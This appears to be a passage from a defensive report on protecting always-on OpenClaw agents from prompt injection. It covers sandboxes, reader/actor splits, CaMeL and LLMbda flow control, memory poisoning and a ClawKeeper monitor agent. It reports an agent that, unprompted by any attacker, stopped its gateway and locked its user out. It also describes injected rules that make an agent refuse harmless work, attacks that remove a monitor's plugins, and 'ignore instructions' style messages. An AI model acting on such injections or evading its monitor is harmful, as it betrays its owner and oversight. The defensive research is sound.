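National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this leaves out actions caused by prompt injection. The agencies wanted to distinguish between an agent that departs from its task and one that an attacker directs, and the two call for different investigations. But an organisation that records only control incidents would miss the backup theft. It would also have trouble classifying a case in which an attacker supplied a false fact and the agent chose the harmful action itself.

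NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), followed on November 9. It classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It is meant to give standards writers a shared vocabulary. An owner deciding whether to let an agent read email overnight will get more practical help from the identity principles and OpenClaw's trust model.

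## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Nobody can guarantee that a model will refuse every injection, so the remaining defences limit what a hijacked agent can access, remember and send. These limits also make the agent less useful, and few studies measure by how much.

### OpenClaw's sandbox

OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so the reports that found it off or optional were right. As of September 2026, *Configuration — agent sandboxing* lists the default mode as "off" and states that the listed values are the program's actual defaults. The draft threat model probably calls Docker the default because OpenClaw uses Docker, a common program for running containers, once an owner turns sandboxing on.

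An owner can put every session in a container ("all") or every session except the main one ("non-main"). OpenClaw's minimal example uses "non-main", but this is a poor choice for an agent that reads email during heartbeats. Heartbeats run in the main session by default, so a command from a hostile email would run directly on the owner's computer.

By default, the container has no network connection and no access to the agent's workspace. Those limits block many thefts and lasting changes, and a sandbox stopped AgentWorm completely. The owner can make the workspace readable or writable, but a writable workspace lets a hijacked agent edit AGENTS.md again.

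The gateway stays outside the container, and so does any command the owner allows to run with "elevated" access. A sandboxed agent can still misuse the owner's accounts.

The main drawback of running skills in a container is that some of them break. Commands that download software fail without a network, the standard container lacks Node (a program that some skills need), and skills can't read access keys stored on the host unless the owner passes them in. Each exception an owner makes to get a skill working removes some of the protection.

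*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an agent did damage with no attacker involved, even though a file restriction worked. A user told the agent to eliminate the risk from a suspicious web crawler and not to ask for confirmation. The agent tried to edit OpenClaw's settings, but the file was outside its permitted folder. It then stopped the gateway process to restart it, but the restart failed and the user was locked out.

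### Separate agents for different people

OpenClaw's built-in default is one shared session for direct messages, but OpenClaw says its command-line setup chooses separate sessions unless the owner has already set something else. Separate sessions protect privacy but don't limit which tools anyone can use.

Running several agents limits more. OpenClaw lets each have its own workspace, sandbox and list of tools, and gives three example profiles:

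| Agent | Sandbox | Files | Shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Off | Full access | Allowed |
| Family | Every session | Read-only | Blocked |
| Public | Every session | None | Blocked |

The personal profile is reasonable only if the agent reads only what its owner writes. If it also reads email, the agent that holds the most private data is the least protected.

The guide's example public profile allows the tools for messaging other sessions and starting new ones, but its advice elsewhere is to block both for any agent that handles untrusted content. Although the profile limits which sessions the agent can see, blocking both tools is safer.

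OpenClaw stops people other than the owner from using the tools for scheduled jobs and gateway settings. But according to OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent with the message tool can by default send messages to other conversations and channels. An agent in a family group could therefore pass the group's messages to someone outside it, unless the owner restricts the agent to sending messages in that chat.

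Separate agents don't help when hostile text arrives inside a permitted person's request. They also take more upkeep, and relatives can't ask a read-only agent to change anything.

### A reader that can't act

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested splitting email work between two agents, a reader and an actor. The reader sees the emails and can only save a summary. The actor can send email but sees only that summary.

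The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 distinct attacks that had worked in the contest and tested them on a single OpenClaw agent running gpt-5-mini. Only 649 (2.83%) still worked, and these became the test set for the defences.

| Configuration | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
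| One agent | 649 | 100%, by selection |
| One agent, summary in fixed fields | 92 | 14.2% |
| Reader and actor, free-text summary | 2 | 0.3% |
| Reader and actor, summary in fixed fields | 0 | 0% |

Most of the benefit came from taking the email tool away from the reader, because no wording can give it a tool that the software hasn't provided.

In the full version, none of the attacks succeeded, but 63.7% of the injections leaked into the summaries. A filter checked the summaries for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common injection phrases, but it only recorded what it found and let every summary through. The attacks failed because the actor didn't follow what remained of the injections.

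An attacker who knew about the split would write the message to influence the actor. The fixed fields include a summary of the body and a list of action items, and the action items are an obvious place for a planted request. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive summarization.

They also didn't measure how well the two agents did their job. The benchmark's basic task is to summarise emails, which doesn't require the agent to send anything, whereas a real assistant has to answer some of them. An accurate summary can also repeat an email's false claim that the owner's manager approved a payment. Blocking every summary that contains an email address would stop some thefts, but it would also prevent the agent from telling the owner about a friend's new address.

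### Tracking where data goes

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds information-flow control, meaning that the software tracks where each value came from and where it may go. Suppose the owner asks the agent to send some meeting notes to the address in Bob's latest email. Following the account in *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of the design, this would work as follows:

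1. A planning model reads only the owner's request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send the notes.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
3. The software stores the address with a label that records its source and who may read it.
4. Before sending the notes, the software checks the labels against a policy.

Bob's email can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. The email could still contain a false address, which the separation alone wouldn't catch. The policy can block private notes from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted email.

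A strict policy also blocks actions that the owner requested. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its task success on the banking tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which studies injections that cross from one agent to another, calls CaMeL's loss of task success on AgentDojo "comparatively modest". The banking tasks are only part of the benchmark, so the average loss could be smaller, but owners would most want the checks on payments.

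Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it in a step that depends on a secret. But a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, for example whenever a bank balance is above some limit. The loop that reruns failed programs leaks too, because each run can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret. Twenty answers are enough to identify any whole number up to about a million. These leaks are gaps in CaMeL's guarantee, but they would not be easy to exploit, because an attacker would first have to influence the program, which CaMeL makes difficult.

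Garby and colleagues propose an alternative called LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that data can't influence results its label bars it from affecting. The one exception is that someone may learn something from whether a program finishes. Randori, an agent built in LLMbda, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

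These designs are better suited to an always-on agent's nightly job with fixed instructions, where the planning model can start from a trusted request, than to an instruction like "Deal with my inbox", where the right steps depend on what the emails ask for.

### Memory and standing instructions

A label on a memory is useful only if the software checks it before the agent acts. OpenClaw's labels keep untrusted text out of some automatic memory steps. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) proposes applying the same idea to scheduled jobs, so the software can refuse to create a job when an outsider's text prompted the request. OpenClaw's command approvals can miss the outsider's influence because they examine the visible command, not the origin of the data behind it. The paper maps this check onto OpenClaw's code, but its main experiment is only planned.

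Tracking influence is harder than tracking copied text, since a model can act on a stranger's claim without repeating it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) provides a benchmark for this with 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, an attacker's content reaches or influences a later action, sometimes in another session. The benchmark tests whether a defence detects that connection, not whether the action is harmful.

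Deng and colleagues propose checking each memory before the agent saves it. In their example, an attacker got OpenClaw to save a rule against answering any request that mentioned C++, and the agent later refused to write a harmless program. A check for entries that look like rules could catch that one, but it would probably miss the plain false statements in the heartbeat study.

They also suggest taking regular snapshots of memory so that an owner can restore a clean version. Restoring a snapshot undoes the damage only after somebody notices it, and the owner loses every true note saved since the snapshot.

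Putting expiry dates on an agent's saved notes would limit how long a planted claim can do harm. If notes from outsiders lasted three days, a false address saved on Monday would be gone by Friday. But the agent would also lose a real note about a change to the following week's flight, and an attacker could send the false claim again. No published test appears to have measured how much expiry would help.

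The case for making standing instructions read-only is clearer. OpenClaw's read-only workspace setting prevents a hijacked agent from editing AGENTS.md or SOUL.md, but it also disables the agent's file-writing tools, so the agent can't keep daily notes as usual. ClawKeeper, a security add-on for OpenClaw, stores digital fingerprints of both files and the main settings file and reports any change. The agent can keep working normally, but it may already have followed an altered instruction by the time the owner sees the warning.

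### Restricting where data can go

An agent that can contact only approved addresses can't upload files to an attacker's server or download a second script from it. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a sandbox for coding agents that blocks all outgoing web and remote-login traffic unless a rule permits the destination.

OpenClaw's containers have no network access by default, but that setting doesn't cover every way an agent can reach the internet. The browser tool has its own optional list of permitted sites. OpenClaw lists address restrictions for the tool that fetches web pages among its recommendations for future work.

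An attacker can also send stolen data through a permitted site, for example by having an agent that may use GitHub post the data there. An email tool needs its own list of permitted recipients, and owners have to turn off link previews separately. The main drawback is that an agent limited to a short list of permitted sites can't research a question on the open web.

### Owner approval and a supervising agent

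An owner can stop a harmful action by refusing it, but only if they read the request. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day and one request a month is malicious. Only one request in 1,200 is then malicious, so an owner who approves everything by habit will be right 99.9% of the time but will also approve the malicious one.

No study appears to have measured how quickly owners of always-on agents stop reading approval requests. The evidence is anecdotal. For example, one owner loosened the settings after spending time on approvals every day.

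Even a careful owner may not see enough to decide whether to approve an agent's action. Deng and colleagues describe an attack that assembled a harmful script through a series of file edits and then asked the agent to run it. Each request looked minor on its own. The owner also can't tell from a request to run a command that the idea came from a stranger's email.

Asking owners to approve fewer actions should help them focus on the ones that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new people. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains how Claude Code users can decide once which files and network addresses commands may access. The operating system then enforces those limits, and most commands run without a request for approval.

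*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a second agent to monitor the first and decide when to pause it until the owner confirms. In the paper's demonstrations, the second agent paused a disguised command and a task with too many tool calls, and it stopped an agent that a user had told to keep retrying a failed command.

The watcher runs as a separate program, so a hijacked agent can't simply uninstall it, but it gets its information through plugins inside the agent it supervises. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that an attacker can have an agent remove its own plugins, so the watcher should at least raise an alarm if it loses the connection. It also reads the supervised agent's conversation and could be misled by the same injected text.

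Running both agents on one machine roughly doubles the computing load. A watcher in the cloud avoids that but receives the owner's conversations.

### Results against fixed attacks

| Defence | Fixed attacks tested | Attack success | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader and actor, fixed fields | 649 emails | 100% before, 0% after | Not measured |
| ClawKeeper | 140 cases | About 12% after, no figure for before | Included in the same score |
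| Randori | 1,296 banking runs | 0.15% with the defence | Similar to CaMeL without its checks |

ClawKeeper's test had 20 attacks in each of seven categories, including prompt injection, leaked passwords and malicious skills. The agent ran on GLM-5, and two people judged every result. ClawKeeper blocked 85% to 90% of the attacks in each category and 123 of 140 overall. Seven other security tools blocked 45% to 70%, and none covered more than three categories.

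Liu and colleagues didn't report how many of the attacks OpenClaw would have refused without ClawKeeper, so those figures don't show how much ClawKeeper added. Their examples are also fairly blatant, such as a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and steal a login key. A defence counted as successful only if it left legitimate functions intact, but there is no separate score for ordinary tasks, so an owner can't tell how often ClawKeeper would interfere with them. Each category had 20 attacks, so a difference of five percentage points is a single attack.

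*Taming OpenClaw* has no comparable rates. Deng and colleagues demonstrate attacks at five stages of an agent's work and propose defences for each. Their table shows which threats each defence is meant to cover, not measured results.

Success rates also count small and large harms equally. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) proposes comparing the access an agent gains during the same task with and without an injection. That measure would suit these defences well, since they aim to limit the harm a successful attack does.

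### Attackers who adapt

There are no published results for the reader-actor split or ClawKeeper against an attacker who studies the defence and revises the attack, so the low rates in the table are weak evidence of how well either would stop a determined attacker.

Hard limits on what an agent can do should hold up better than filters, which have to recognise each new wording of an attack. An agent that reads incoming messages but has no email tool can't send email, whatever the attacker writes. The attacker's best remaining option is to deceive whoever reads the agent's summary of them.

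LLMbda offers the strongest guarantee so far, because one of its proofs holds even when the attacker chooses every untrusted input. But it doesn't ensure that the owner's policy is wise. If the policy lets the contents of an email determine who receives a payment, the attacker can choose the recipient.

The experiment planned in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* would fill part of the gap. It calls for at least 200 runs per condition, with 50 harmless exchanges between planting an attack and trying to trigger it. The attacker would adapt to the defence, and 50 ordinary tasks would measure how much the defence hinders normal work.

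### One assistant with three jobs

Consider an assistant that reads its owner's email, answers questions in a family group and backs up the owner's documents every night. With OpenClaw's defaults, one agent could do all of this on the owner's computer, with a shell and no approval requests. The following arrangement splits the work:

| Path | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's direct messages | The owner's messages, calendar and notes, plus email summaries | Reply to the owner, edit the calendar, save email drafts |
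| Incoming email | One email at a time | Save a summary in fixed fields |
| Family group | Messages from listed relatives, a shared calendar | Reply in that group |
| Nightly backup | The documents folder | Copy it to one server and report the result |

The first three paths each have their own agent and workspace. All sessions run in a sandbox, and the owner's notes and standing files are read-only. None of the agents can run commands, create jobs, change the gateway's settings or message other sessions, so the software passes the summaries along. The backup is an ordinary script because a task that never changes doesn't need a model to make decisions. The agents can't access the script or its server address, and a firewall blocks the script from contacting any other server.

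Suppose an email says that the owner's backups have moved to a new server. It asks the assistant to save the new address and reply with the current access key.

1. **Arrival.** OpenClaw's optional email watcher would reject a stranger, but this email comes from a listed friend's hacked account and gets through.
2. **Reading.** The email hijacks the reader completely. The reader has no access key, email tool or network connection, so the most it can do is write a false summary.
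3. **The owner's agent.** This agent believes the summary. It can't save the address in its read-only notes and doesn't have the key, so it drafts a reply without one. The claim stays in the conversation and may mislead the agent later.
4. **The draft.** Nothing goes out unless the owner presses send in their own email program, where they can see the recipient and the text.
5. **The backup.** At night, the script copies the documents to the old server as usual.
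6. **The family group.** The group's agent never sees the email or the summary, so it can't pass the claim on to relatives.

These limits make the assistant considerably less useful to its owner. It can't answer email on its own, search the web or write its own notes, and the owner's relatives can't ask it to add an appointment.

The attacker's one remaining route is through the owner. In the morning, the assistant may tell the owner that the backups have moved, and the owner may change the address in the script by hand. The assistant's summary should therefore name the sender, and the owner should check the claim on the backup company's own website before changing anything.
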